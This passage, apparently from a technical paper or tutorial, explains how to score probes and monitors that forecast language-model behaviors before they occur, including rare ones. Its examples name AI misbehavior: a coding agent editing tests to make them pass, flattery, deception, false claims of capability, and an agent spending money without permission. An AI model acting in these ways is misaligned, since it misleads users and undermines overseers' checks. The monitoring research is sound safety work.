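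Fresh rollouts from each cut help show whether the outcome is still open. If some rollouts show the behavior and others don't, it is open, and the probe is forecasting. If all of them give the same result, the outcome is probably settled, although ten rollouts without the behavior would still occur 35 percent of the time if θ were 0.10. The most interesting prefixes are those where the rollouts all give the same result but the text reader can't tell what the model will do, because a probe that does well there gives a warning that nobody could get from reading the text.

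The evaluator should place the cuts by counting forward from the prompt, which works for all responses and which a monitor can do while the model is still writing. Counting back from the first appearance of the behavior doesn't work for responses that never show it, and leaving those out would remove every possible false alarm. Each response should supply one prefix per cut. If every sentence counts as a separate case, long responses get more weight than short ones, and the base rate among prefixes may differ from the base rate among responses.

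## Scoring forecasts over counts, categories and continuous quantities

A probe can forecast more than whether a behavior occurs. It might give probabilities for several different actions, for levels of severity, or for how many of the next ten rollouts will show the behavior. Each kind of forecast needs a score that uses all the information in it:

| What the probe forecasts | Suitable score |
|---|---|
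| One of several unordered categories | Multi-category Brier score or log score |
| A level on an ordered scale | Ranked probability score |
| A single number | Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) |
| A distribution over the behavior rate θ | Log score or ranked probability score of the observed count |
| A list of numbers, such as activations | Energy score |

All of these scores are proper, and lower is better for each of them.

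### Unordered categories

Suppose that a coding agent's tests fail, and a probe forecasts whether the agent will fix the code, edit the tests, ask the user or give up. The multi-category Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the categories:

Brier = Σ (p_c − o_c)²

Here p_c is the forecast probability of category c, and o_c is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. With two categories, the result is twice the Brier score used so far, because the same error counts once for each category. The log score is −ln p_c for the category that occurred.

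The two scores can disagree about which forecast was better. In this example, the agent edits the tests:

| Fix code | Edit tests | Ask user | Give up | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.61 |
| 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.61 |

Both forecasts gave the same probability to what happened, so their log scores are equal. The first forecast has a worse Brier score because it put 0.60 on a single wrong category. Du's objection to scores that depend on the probabilities given to outcomes that did not occur matters here, though it made little difference for yes-or-no forecasts. If a developer only cares whether the agent edits the tests, it is simpler to merge the other three categories and use the ordinary Brier score.

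The correction for sampling noise also applies to forecasts over categories. An evaluator who compares the forecast with the share ȳ_c of K rollouts in each category c subtracts Σ ȳ_c(1 − ȳ_c)/(K − 1).

### Ordered severity levels

Flattery comes in degrees, and a forecast of "marked" flattery is closer to the truth than a forecast of "none" when the response turns out to be severely flattering. The multi-category Brier score ignores this order. The ranked probability score (RPS) takes it into account by comparing cumulative probabilities:

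RPS = Σ (P_c − O_c)², summed over every level except the highest.

P_c is the forecast probability of level c or lower, and O_c is 1 if the outcome was at level c or lower and 0 otherwise. Ferro and colleagues (2008) describe the RPS as the multi-category Brier score applied to nested categories. It adds up the Brier scores for three yes-or-no questions, which are whether the flattery is absent, whether it is at most slight, and whether it is at most marked.

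Suppose that a judge rates a response as severe, the highest of four levels, and two probes had made these forecasts:

| | None | Slight | Marked | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probe B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probe A, cumulative | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Probe B, cumulative | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Outcome, cumulative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Probe A's RPS is 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.74, and probe B's is 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.38. Both probes have a multi-category Brier score of 0.94 and a log score of 1.61, so only the RPS is better for probe A, which put more probability close to the observed level of flattery.

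The RPS weights every boundary between levels equally. If the evaluator splits "slight" into two levels, errors at the mild end of the scale count more. An evaluator who mainly cares about severe cases can give the last boundary a larger weight, and the score stays proper as long as the weights don't depend on the forecast or the outcome. Some software divides the total by the number of boundaries, so published scores may not be directly comparable.

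### A single number

Some forecasts concern a quantity, such as how long a response will be or how much money an agent will spend. The CRPS extends the RPS to a continuous scale by integrating the squared difference over every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of a value of at most z, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, the documentation of a software package for computing scores, gives an equivalent form that is easier to use with samples:

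CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term favors forecasts close to the outcome, and the second offsets the first term's penalty for spread. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

The table gives the scores of four forecasts of a response's length. All four are centered on 400 tokens, and the last three are normal distributions:

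| Forecast | CRPS if the length is 400 | CRPS if the length is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 400 | 0 | 100 |
| Standard deviation 20 | 5 | 89 |
| Standard deviation 100 | 23 | 60 |
| Standard deviation 300 | 70 | 83 |

Piskorz and colleagues' probes output seven quantiles instead of a full distribution, and an evaluator can score each one with the pinball loss. The α-quantile is the value that the outcome y should fall below with probability α. If the probe forecasts q for that quantile, the loss is α(y − q) when y is above q and (1 − α)(q − y) when y is below q. For a 90 percent quantile, the loss is 9 if the outcome is 10 tokens above the forecast and 1 if it is 10 tokens below. Twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels equals the CRPS.

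Turning a quantity into a yes-or-no question can reverse a ranking of forecasters. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 28 language models on forecasts about simulated strategy games. For the most distant forecasts, models with higher general capability tended to have a worse CRPS (a rank correlation of −0.42) but better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions (0.45, for 27 models). The reversal also appeared in Brier scores derived from the same numerical forecasts, so the question format can't explain it. The more capable models extended growth trends further upward, and when the growth broke, the top of their forecast range was far above the outcome. A Brier score for a single threshold doesn't account for the size of such a miss.

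The CRPS, by contrast, has no upper limit, so a few cases with huge values can dominate the average. When Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts of hyperinflation, they divided the CRPS by the scale of each series. An evaluator of spending forecasts may want to scale the score in a similar way, or to forecast the logarithm of the amount.

### A distribution over the behavior rate

We can't observe θ, so we can't score a probe's distribution over θ against its true value. Scoring it against ȳ, the share of K rollouts that show the behavior, favors forecasts that are too wide. If θ is 0.5, a probe that puts all its probability on 0.5 has an expected CRPS of 0.123 against the share from ten rollouts. A probe whose forecast matches the distribution of the share of heads in ten fair coin tosses has a lower, and therefore better, expected CRPS of 0.088, although it is less accurate about θ.

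The solution is to convert the forecast into probabilities for the observed count and score those. If the rate were known to be θ, the chance of s positive rollouts in K would follow the binomial formula. The forecast for the count averages this over the probe's distribution:

Pr(s) = E[ K! / (s!(K − s)!) × θ^s (1 − θ)^(K − s) ].

When the forecast is a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, the average has an exact formula, the beta-binomial:

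Pr(s) = K! / (s!(K − s)!) × β(s + a, K − s + b) / β(a, b)

Here a and b set the shape of the distribution, whose mean is a/(a + b), and β is a standard mathematical function. Beta(2, 8) has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The table compares it with a forecast that θ is exactly 0.2:

| Positive rollouts out of 10 | Probability, Beta(2, 8) | Log score | Probability, fixed 0.2 | Log score |
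|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.211 | 1.56 | 0.107 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 0.209 | 1.57 | 0.302 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 0.0104 | 4.57 | 0.0008 | 7.15 |

The fixed forecast scores better when the count is 2, while the beta forecast scores better at 0 and much better at 7. The fixed forecast has the better average score if all the prompts that receive this forecast have a rate of 0.2, while the beta forecast does if their rates follow a Beta(2, 8) distribution. The Brier score for single rollouts can't distinguish the two forecasts, because both give the next rollout a 20 percent chance of showing the behavior.

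Counts are ordered, so the RPS is an alternative that stays finite even if a probe forecasts a rate of exactly 0.

### How much the counts reveal

The number of rollouts per prompt limits what an evaluator can learn about the distribution of θ. With one rollout, the evaluator can estimate only the average rate. A second rollout also lets them estimate the variance. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, prove more generally that K labels per case are enough to recover the first K moments of the distribution, which are the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^K.

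In the running example, the rate is 0 for 52 percent of prompts, 0.5 for 36 percent and 1 for 12 percent. A Beta(0.225, 0.525) distribution has the same mean, 0.30, and the same variance, 0.12, but gives no special weight to a rate of 0.5.

| | Rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 | Beta(0.225, 0.525) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of 2 rollouts positive | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Both of 2 rollouts positive | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| None of 10 rollouts positive | 0.52 | 0.43 |
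| 5 of 10 rollouts positive | 0.09 | 0.04 |

With two rollouts per prompt, no amount of data could tell these distributions apart. With ten, they give clearly different counts.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *ProbabilityBench*, using short texts, such as credit reports, that they generated from simulated worlds where every case has a known probability. With few labels per case, forecasts could fit the distribution of observed shares well but still be far from the distribution of true probabilities. The gap narrowed with more labels. A good score on counts from two or three rollouts is therefore weak evidence that a probe has the whole distribution right.

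Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that no loss function seems to reward a model for faithfully reporting its own uncertainty about a probability, as proper scores do for the probability itself. Scoring counts doesn't get around this result, because it tests whether the rates of prompts with the same forecast are distributed as the forecast states. A forecast distribution that is wide only because the probe had little training data will score badly if the prompts all have similar rates.

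### PIT and rank histograms

Weather forecasters use a histogram of the probability integral transform (PIT) to check whether their forecast distributions are too wide, too narrow or off-center, which a score doesn't show. The PIT is F(y), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the outcome y. If the forecasts are calibrated, the outcome falls in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution 10 percent of the time, and likewise for every other tenth, so the histogram is flat.

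A U-shaped histogram means too many outcomes fall at the extremes, usually because the forecasts are too narrow. A hump in the middle suggests the forecasts are too wide, and a slope suggests they are too high or too low. A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are informative. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution would also produce a flat histogram.

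Counts need a modified version because F jumps from one count to the next, so the plain PIT isn't uniform even for a perfect forecast. The usual fix is to pick a random point within the jump:

u = F(s − 1) + V × Pr(s), with V drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

When seven of ten rollouts are positive, the randomized probability integral transform (PIT) draws a value between 0.985 and 0.996 for the Beta(2, 8) forecast, and between 0.9991 and 0.9999 for the fixed rate of 0.2. An evaluator can avoid the randomness by spreading each case's weight evenly over its interval.

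If the forecast is a set of samples, the evaluator can check calibration with a rank histogram. The evaluator sorts the samples, records where the outcome falls among them and repeats this for many cases. With four samples there are five possible positions, and if the forecasts are calibrated, the outcome falls in each 20 percent of the time. Counts often produce ties between the outcome and the samples, which the evaluator should break at random.

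The samples must represent the same quantity as the outcome. If a probe supplies samples of θ and the outcome is a share of ten rollouts, the evaluator should first use each sampled θ to simulate ten rollouts. Naveau and Bessac mention that some evaluators in meteorology likewise add simulated measurement error to forecasts before comparing them with observations. As with reliability diagrams, rollouts of the same prompt share a forecast, so they aren't independent entries in the histogram.

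### Comparing spread with error

A related check compares how much the samples vary with how wrong their average is. If the outcome and the M samples all come from the same distribution with variance σ², the average of the samples has variance σ²/M. The expected squared distance between that average and the outcome is therefore

σ² (1 + 1/M).

With four samples, the mean squared error should be 1.25 times the average variance of the samples. A larger error suggests the forecasts are too narrow or consistently off-center, and a smaller one suggests they are too wide.

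The evaluator can also sort the cases by forecast spread and check whether the error rises with it. A probe could have the right spread on average but give every prompt the same spread, in which case its spread would not help identify the prompts where the model is least predictable.

### Forecasts made of a few samples

When a forecast is a small set of samples, ordinary scores can favor samples from the wrong distribution. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives an example with an event that occurs a quarter of the time and a forecast that consists of one sample, 0 or 1. A sample from the correct distribution has an expected Brier score of 3/8. A forecast that is always 0 has a better (lower) expected score of 1/4, even though it never predicts the event.

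The reason is again sampling noise, this time in the forecast. If the forecast is the share of M samples drawn with probability p, its expected Brier score is

(p − θ)² + θ(1 − θ) + p(1 − p)/M.

The last term gets smaller as p moves toward 0 or 1, so the score favors overconfidence. Ferro calculated how large the effect is for the Brier score and for the CRPS of a normally distributed quantity:

| Number of samples | Best p for the ordinary Brier score when θ = 0.25 | Best standard deviation for the ordinary CRPS when the true one is 1 |
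|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

A fair score removes this bias. Its expected value is best when the samples come from the same distribution as the outcome. For the Brier score, the evaluator subtracts p̂(1 − p̂)/(M − 1), where p̂ is the share of samples with the behavior. This is the same correction used for K rollouts, applied to the forecast instead of the outcome. For the CRPS, the evaluator averages |X − X′| only over pairs of different samples, dividing the sum by M(M − 1) instead of M².

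Fair scores can look odd in single cases. With two samples, one positive and one negative, the fair Brier score is 0 whatever the outcome, the same as for a perfect forecast. With one sample, no useful fair score exists. The correction also assumes that samples are independent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the adjusted CRPS is no longer fair when samples depend on one another. A developer who trains a forecaster to produce several samples jointly could run into this problem.

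A fair log score is harder to construct than a fair CRPS, which works for any continuous distribution. The fair log score in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) is unbiased only if the samples are normally distributed.

Whether to use a fair score depends on what the evaluator wants to judge. The ordinary score measures how good the samples themselves are as a forecast, so it suits a case where a developer will act on only four samples. For this reason, scoringrules uses it by default. A fair score is better for judging the process that generates the samples, or for comparing a forecaster that supplied four samples with one that supplied 64.

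### The energy score

The energy score extends the CRPS to lists of numbers by replacing absolute differences with straight-line distances:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

The energy score needs only samples, so it suits forecasters that can't state a probability for each possible list. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, used it to train a language model to produce a vector that represents several tokens at once. They note that the score remains strictly proper if the distances are raised to any power between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, it reduces to the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast's mean, so it ignores the rest of the distribution.

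With the usual power of 1, the energy score responds strongly to errors in the mean but weakly to some other errors. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) found that forecasting a correlation of 0.3 when the true one was −0.8 changed the score by only 5 percent. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) recounts a similar result, in which forecasting no correlation when the true correlation was perfect changed the score by 7 percent. A small change can still be detectable with enough cases. But *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) found that the ability of multivariate scores to detect errors generally falls as the number of dimensions grows and rises with the number of forecast samples.

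### Forecasting activations before the answer

He and Jiralerspong used the energy score in 4,096 dimensions. Their target was the average activation over all the tokens of an answer, at layer 18 of the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They sampled four answers to each of 500,000 prompts from a collection of real conversations, and trained four kinds of forecaster to predict the answer's average activation from the activations on the prompt:

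- A linear regression gave a single best guess from the last token of the prompt.
- A neural network gave a single best guess from the whole prompt, summarized in 32 segments.
- A Gaussian model placed a normal distribution around the neural network's guess.
- A flow model turned random noise into possible answer activations in a series of small steps.

Forecasts of the average answer were fairly accurate, even for unfamiliar prompts. On 3,000 new prompts, the linear regression explained 78 percent of the variance in average activations across prompts, the neural network 87 percent and the mean of the flow's forecasts 85 percent. The neural network explained 73 percent on WeirdChat, a set of prompts absent from the forecasters' training data, and 68 percent on a set of instruction-following tasks.

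The flow's energy score on the new prompts was 0.0675, after division by the square root of the number of dimensions. This score is hard to interpret alone, because when answers vary, even a perfect forecast has a positive expected score, equal to half the average distance between two answers to the same prompt. An evaluator can estimate that minimum from the existing rollouts, just as repeated rollouts give the skill ceiling for a yes-or-no behavior.

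He and Jiralerspong also trained forecasters on 100,000 prompts for two models. The table shows results for forecasts made from each model's own activations on the prompt. The variance ratio divides the average variance of the forecast samples by the variance of the real answers. The spread correlation is the rank correlation, across prompts, between the two variances.

| Answering model | Forecaster | Test rollouts per prompt | Energy score | Spread correlation | Variance ratio |
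|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Gaussian | 8 | 0.0717 | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | Flow | 8 | 0.0723 | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 4 | Gaussian | 4 | 0.0109 | 0.01 | 2.41 |
| Gemma 4 | Flow | 4 | 0.0107 | 0.37 | 2.31 |

Energy scores depend on the scale of a model's activations, so they can't be compared across models. Gemma 4's lower scores therefore aren't evidence that its answers are easier to forecast. For Gemma 4, the forecasters were poor at identifying which prompts produced the most varied answers.

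The two forecasters for Qwen3.5 have nearly the same energy score but quite different spreads. In the main experiment, He and Jiralerspong used the energy score on validation prompts to choose between a Gaussian model with the same spread for every prompt and one whose spread depended on the prompt. With up to 100,000 training prompts, they chose the first, which had a spread correlation near zero. With 200,000, they chose the second, and the correlation rose to 0.82. Evidently, the energy score barely distinguished a forecaster that could identify unpredictable prompts from one that could not.

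### Are the forecasts really too wide?

In the main experiment, with four test rollouts per prompt, the variance ratios ranged from 1.3 to 2.0. These ratios suggest that every forecast distribution was too wide, but they depend on the divisor used to compute the variance of the real answers, and the paper doesn't state that divisor.

As with yes-or-no outcomes, dividing by K instead of K − 1 makes the estimated variance, on average, only (K − 1)/K of the true variance. With four rollouts, that fraction is 3/4, so a forecaster with exactly the right spread would appear to have a ratio of 1.33. If the researchers divided by K, correcting for this lowers the range of 1.3 to 2.0 to about 1.0 to 1.5.

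The results with eight rollouts offer a partial check on the divisor, since dividing by 8 instead of 7 inflates the ratio by only 14 percent. The flow's ratio for Qwen3.5 is 1.14, which is what a perfectly calibrated spread would give with a divisor of 8. It is also lower than any ratio in the main experiment, as expected if the divisor was K. However, these forecasters had different training data, and the flow's ratio varied by about 0.11 between repeats, so the comparison can't establish which divisor the researchers used. Correcting for a divisor of 8 would reduce the Gaussian's ratio for Qwen3.5 to 1.33 and the two ratios for Gemma 4 to about 1.8 and 1.7, so those three forecasts have more variance than the answers with either divisor.

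Even a correctly computed ratio above 1 isn't necessarily a fault. The variance of real answers to one prompt measures only the randomness of the model's sampling. A forecaster that doesn't know a prompt's true average exactly should add its uncertainty about that average. If W is the variance within prompts and U is the forecaster's mean squared error about the true averages, a calibrated forecaster has a ratio of

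1 + U/W.

If U is half of W, the right ratio is 1.5. Comparing spread with error is a better test because it includes both sources of uncertainty.

### From activations to behavior

An accurate forecast of activations may still be a poor forecast of behavior. The energy score treats all directions alike, but a behavior may depend on only a few of them. Suppose that half of a prompt's answers are refusals, and the direction that separates refusals from other answers accounts for 1 percent of the variance among all the answers. A forecast that is perfect in the thousands of other directions but predicts that every answer will be a refusal has an energy score only about 0.5 percent worse than the best possible. Forecasting a refusal probability of 1 for the same prompt would raise the expected Brier score from 0.25, the best possible, to 0.50.

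Conversely, a forecast may correctly predict a refusal but have a poor energy score because it misjudges the answer's length, language or topic. Averaging over the answer is another problem because one deceptive sentence in a long response may hardly change the average.

He and Jiralerspong therefore tested behavior separately. They had GPT-6 Luna label 10,640 answers to the WeirdChat prompts and trained linear probes to detect unwanted behaviors in the activations of real answers. They then applied these probes to the forecast activations. For comparison, they trained other probes to forecast the behaviors directly from the prompt.

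In each of four groups of behaviors, at least one of the four forecasters had a higher AUROC than the direct probe. But the best forecaster was different every time:

| Behavior group | Forecaster with the highest AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any target behavior | Gaussian |
| Safety failures | Flow |
| Self-harm or eating disorders | Neural network |
| Deception or false claims of capability | Linear regression |

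Taking the best of four results gives the forecasters an advantage over a single baseline, especially with only 532 test prompts. A fairer comparison would choose one forecaster on validation prompts before testing. Any real advantage may come from the 500,000 conversations the forecasters learned from, which needed no behavior labels, while the direct probes had only 1,596 training prompts. That advantage would still be useful to a developer, because labels are harder to get than ordinary conversations.

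The forecasters that gave full distributions did not consistently do better than the neural network's single guess, but AUROC may hide part of their benefit. Suppose a behavior probe's raw score would be −4 for 90 percent of a prompt's answers and 4 for the other 10 percent. Converting each score to a probability and then averaging gives 0.11, while converting the average score, −3.2, gives only 0.04. A single guess can therefore greatly understate the probability of an occasional behavior while still ranking the prompts correctly. To check for this, an evaluator would need to compare the probabilities with the labeled rollouts, using the Brier score and a reliability diagram.

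## Verifying forecasts of rare behaviors

In the running example, the behavior occurs in 30 percent of rollouts, so the 2,000 rollouts contain about 600 examples of it. The behaviors that worry safety teams most may occur once in a thousand responses or less often. At one in a thousand, 2,000 rollouts would contain about two examples, with a 14 percent chance of containing none.

### How many rollouts it takes

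An evaluator needs 20,000 rollouts to expect 20 examples of a behavior that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The relative standard error of the estimated rate depends mainly on the number of examples, s, and is about 1/√s, or 22 percent for 20 examples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 rollouts. The 95 percent interval for that rate is about 3.5 to 16 per 100,000.

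An evaluator who sees no examples of a behavior can still set an upper limit on its rate, θ. The chance of seeing none in N independent rollouts is (1 − θ)^N, which falls to 5 percent when θ is about 3/N, so the upper 95 percent limit is about 3/N. For 20,000 rollouts the limit is 0.00015, or 150 cases per million responses.

This limit assumes that the rollouts are independent. Taking 100 rollouts from each of 200 prompts covers only 200 situations. Even if none of those prompts can produce the behavior, up to 3/200, or 1.5 percent, of deployment prompts might.

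OpenAI researchers did a similar calculation before searching ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. They wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing even one of up to ten new kinds. To meet this condition, each kind had to occur in at least 0.00286 percent of responses, or 20 expected cases.

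Developers face the same shortage when they train a probe. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a behavior with rate μ appears about once in 1/μ ordinary rollouts, so training a model to predict it is itself a rare-event problem.

### Scores for very small probabilities

If a behavior occurs once in 1,000 rollouts, always forecasting 0 has a Brier score of 0.001, and always forecasting the base rate scores 0.000999. Both scores look excellent, but neither forecast identifies any risky prompts. Suppose that 0.2 percent of prompts have a behavior rate of 0.5 and the rest have a rate of 0. A perfect probe would then score 0.0005, which is only about 0.0005 better than these useless forecasts. The difference is easier to see in a skill score, where the perfect probe scores 0.50 relative to the base rate forecast.

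For small probabilities, people often care about errors as ratios. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times too low, although the distance is only 0.0009. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a family of proper scores that give each decision threshold t a weight of t^(−α). A larger α puts more weight on small thresholds and so punishes low forecasts more:

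| α | Equivalent score for small probabilities | Penalty for a forecast ten times too low, divided by the penalty for one ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score | 0.01 |
| 1 | Log score | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 4.8 |

The log score penalizes understating a small risk more than overstating it by the same absolute amount, but it penalizes overstating more when both errors are by the same factor. A developer worried about underestimating the risk by a factor of ten would need an α above 1.5. Parulekar and Liu also add a small constant to t, which keeps the penalty finite when a forecast is exactly 0.

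They tested these scores on estimates of how often three small language models would output a particular word or symbol on random inputs. They measured the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. With α = 1.5, their method scored better on two models than a rival method that tended to overestimate, and tied with it on the third. With α = 2, the rival scored better. An evaluator should therefore choose α before seeing the results, based on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

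### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring a probe only on cases where the behavior occurred, as evaluators may do when examples are scarce, rewards high forecasts even when they are wrong. The Brier score in these cases is (1 − p)², where p is the forecast probability, so a probe that always forecasts 1 gets a perfect score of 0. A probe that correctly forecasts 0.001 for prompts with that rate scores 0.998, close to the worst possible score of 1.

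Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and showed that it also affects forecasts of quantities. In their simulation, each outcome was the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and random noise with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, as did the "extremist", who added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5 percent of outcomes |
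|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Always the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist had by far the worst score over all outcomes but the best score on the highest ones. This advantage on the highest outcomes disappeared when the predictable part accounted for most of the variation, because the perfect forecaster could then predict most extremes. When a rare behavior has a low rate on every prompt, the predictable part accounts for little of the variation, so the advantage should remain.

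A test made only of known bad transcripts can't show whether a probe distinguishes them from ordinary ones. Suppose a developer collects 200 deceptive transcripts and reports that a probe assigned 95 percent of them a probability of deception of at least 0.90. A probe that assigns 0.90 to every transcript would reach 100 percent on the same test. The result is informative only alongside the share of ordinary transcripts that also receive at least 0.90.

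Reviews after an incident can mislead in the same way. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which people ask whether the forecast predicted such high demand. On days chosen because demand was extreme, even calibrated forecasts look too low on average. If a model deceives a user after a forecast of 0.02, the reviewer should collect all cases with forecasts near 0.02 and check whether about 2 percent of them were deceptive. Lerch and colleagues confirm that cases can safely be grouped by forecast but not by outcome.

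Giving the positive cases extra weight is a milder version of the same mistake. If each positive counts 50 times as much as a negative, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is

50θ / (50θ + 1 − θ),

which is 0.34 when θ is 0.01. Developers often weight rare cases this way when training a classifier. The resulting probe may rank cases well, but its probabilities will be far too high unless the developer corrects them.

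### Test sets enriched with positives

An evaluator can still add positives to a test set, as long as the calculation corrects for it. The right correction depends on how the evaluator chose those positives.

Oversampling risky prompts changes the averages over the test set but not each prompt's behavior rate θ, so a correct forecast of θ remains correct. To recover the averages for deployment, the evaluator can weight each prompt by its type's share of deployment traffic divided by that type's share of the test set.

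Oversampling finished transcripts by outcome changes the probabilities themselves. Suppose that a share s of the test set is positive and the base rate in deployment is π. By Bayes' rule, a probability p that is calibrated on the test set becomes p′ in deployment, where

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π/(1 − π)] / [s/(1 − s)].

When half the test set is positive but the base rate is 1 percent, correcting a forecast of 0.90 means multiplying its odds of 9 to 1 by 1/99. This gives odds of 0.091, or a probability of 0.083. In a linear probe, the correction only lowers the constant b by 4.6, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

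To estimate the score in deployment, the evaluator weights each positive by π/s and each negative by (1 − π)/(1 − s), which here are 0.02 and 1.98. These weights are legitimate because they restore the deployment mix instead of exaggerating the positives. Consider an invented probe that gives 0.90 to 90 percent of positives and 10 percent of negatives, and 0.10 to everything else:

| Base rate | Forecasts | Brier score | Base-rate forecast's score | Skill |
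|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Original | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1 percent | Original | 0.090 | 0.0099 | −8.1 |
| 1 percent | Corrected | 0.0092 | 0.0099 | 0.07 |

The AUROC is 0.90 in every row. A probe that looks strong on a balanced test set can therefore have very little skill in deployment, even with the right correction.

The correction needs a good estimate of π. If the base rate were 0.1 percent, the forecast of 0.90 would become 0.009 instead of 0.083. The correction also assumes that the positives and negatives in the test set each resemble those in deployment. This assumption often fails, and reweighting by class cannot fix the mismatch. For example, researchers may write blatant lies as positives and take the negatives from unrelated, harmless conversations.

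A selected test set can be a poor guide to ordinary use. Williams and colleagues forecast whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common from one model to the next. They first used one of OpenAI's standard evaluations, which consists of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these forecasts had the right direction in 7 of 13 cases. Forecasts based on a random sample of ordinary conversations were right in 12 of 13.

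### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged cases that show the behavior, and recall is the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor flags. If f is the share of negatives that it flags by mistake, then

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π)f].

Suppose a monitor flags every forecast of 0.90 from the invented probe, which gives a recall of 0.90 and an f of 0.10:

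| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.90 |
| 10 percent | 0.50 |
| 1 percent | 0.083 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.009 |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall, so it depends on the base rate too. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore much better than random for a behavior with a base rate of 1 percent but worse than random for one with a base rate of 50 percent.

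He and Jiralerspong plotted the base rate next to each AUPRC. The neural network that forecasts the average activation had a higher AUPRC than the direct probe in all four behavior groups, though some of the gains were small. Their test prompts came from WeirdChat, a catalog of unexpected model behaviors, where such behaviors are probably much more common than in everyday use. AUPRC would therefore probably be lower in deployment, even if the probe separated positives from negatives equally well.

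Estimating precision for a rare behavior takes many negatives. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 0.90 and flags none of 1,000 ordinary transcripts. By the 3/N rule, the false positive rate f could still be as high as 0.003. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, precision could then be anywhere from 23 to 100 percent. Ordinary transcripts are plentiful, so an evaluator can collect many thousands. However, judge errors become a serious problem when so few cases are truly positive.

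### Severe outcomes

Some behaviors differ in size as well as frequency, such as how much money an agent spends without permission. Forecasters of extreme weather have developed several tools for such cases, and each answers a different question:

| Tool | Question |
|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted score | Which forecast is better for values above a chosen level? |
| Tail calibration | Do the forecasts give the right frequency and size of large values? |
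| Extremal dependence index | How well do yes-or-no alarms separate events from non-events as the events become rarer? |

The threshold-weighted CRPS adds a weight w(z) to the ordinary formula:

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

To concentrate on spending above $1,000, an evaluator sets w(z) to 1 above that amount and 0 below it. The weight depends on the threshold z and not on the outcome y, so every case still counts, including those where a forecast warned of heavy spending that never happened. Suppose that an agent spends $5,000 in 2 percent of runs and $100 in the rest:

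| Forecast | Score if it spends $100 | Score if it spends $5,000 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent chance of $5,000, otherwise $100 | 1.6 | 3,842 | 78.4 |
| Always $100 | 0 | 4,000 | 80 |
| Always $5,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 3,920 |

Scoring only the expensive runs would favor the last forecast, but averaging the scores over all runs favors the correct one. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a threshold-weighted score also ranked the perfect forecaster first (0.018) and the extremist far behind (0.575).

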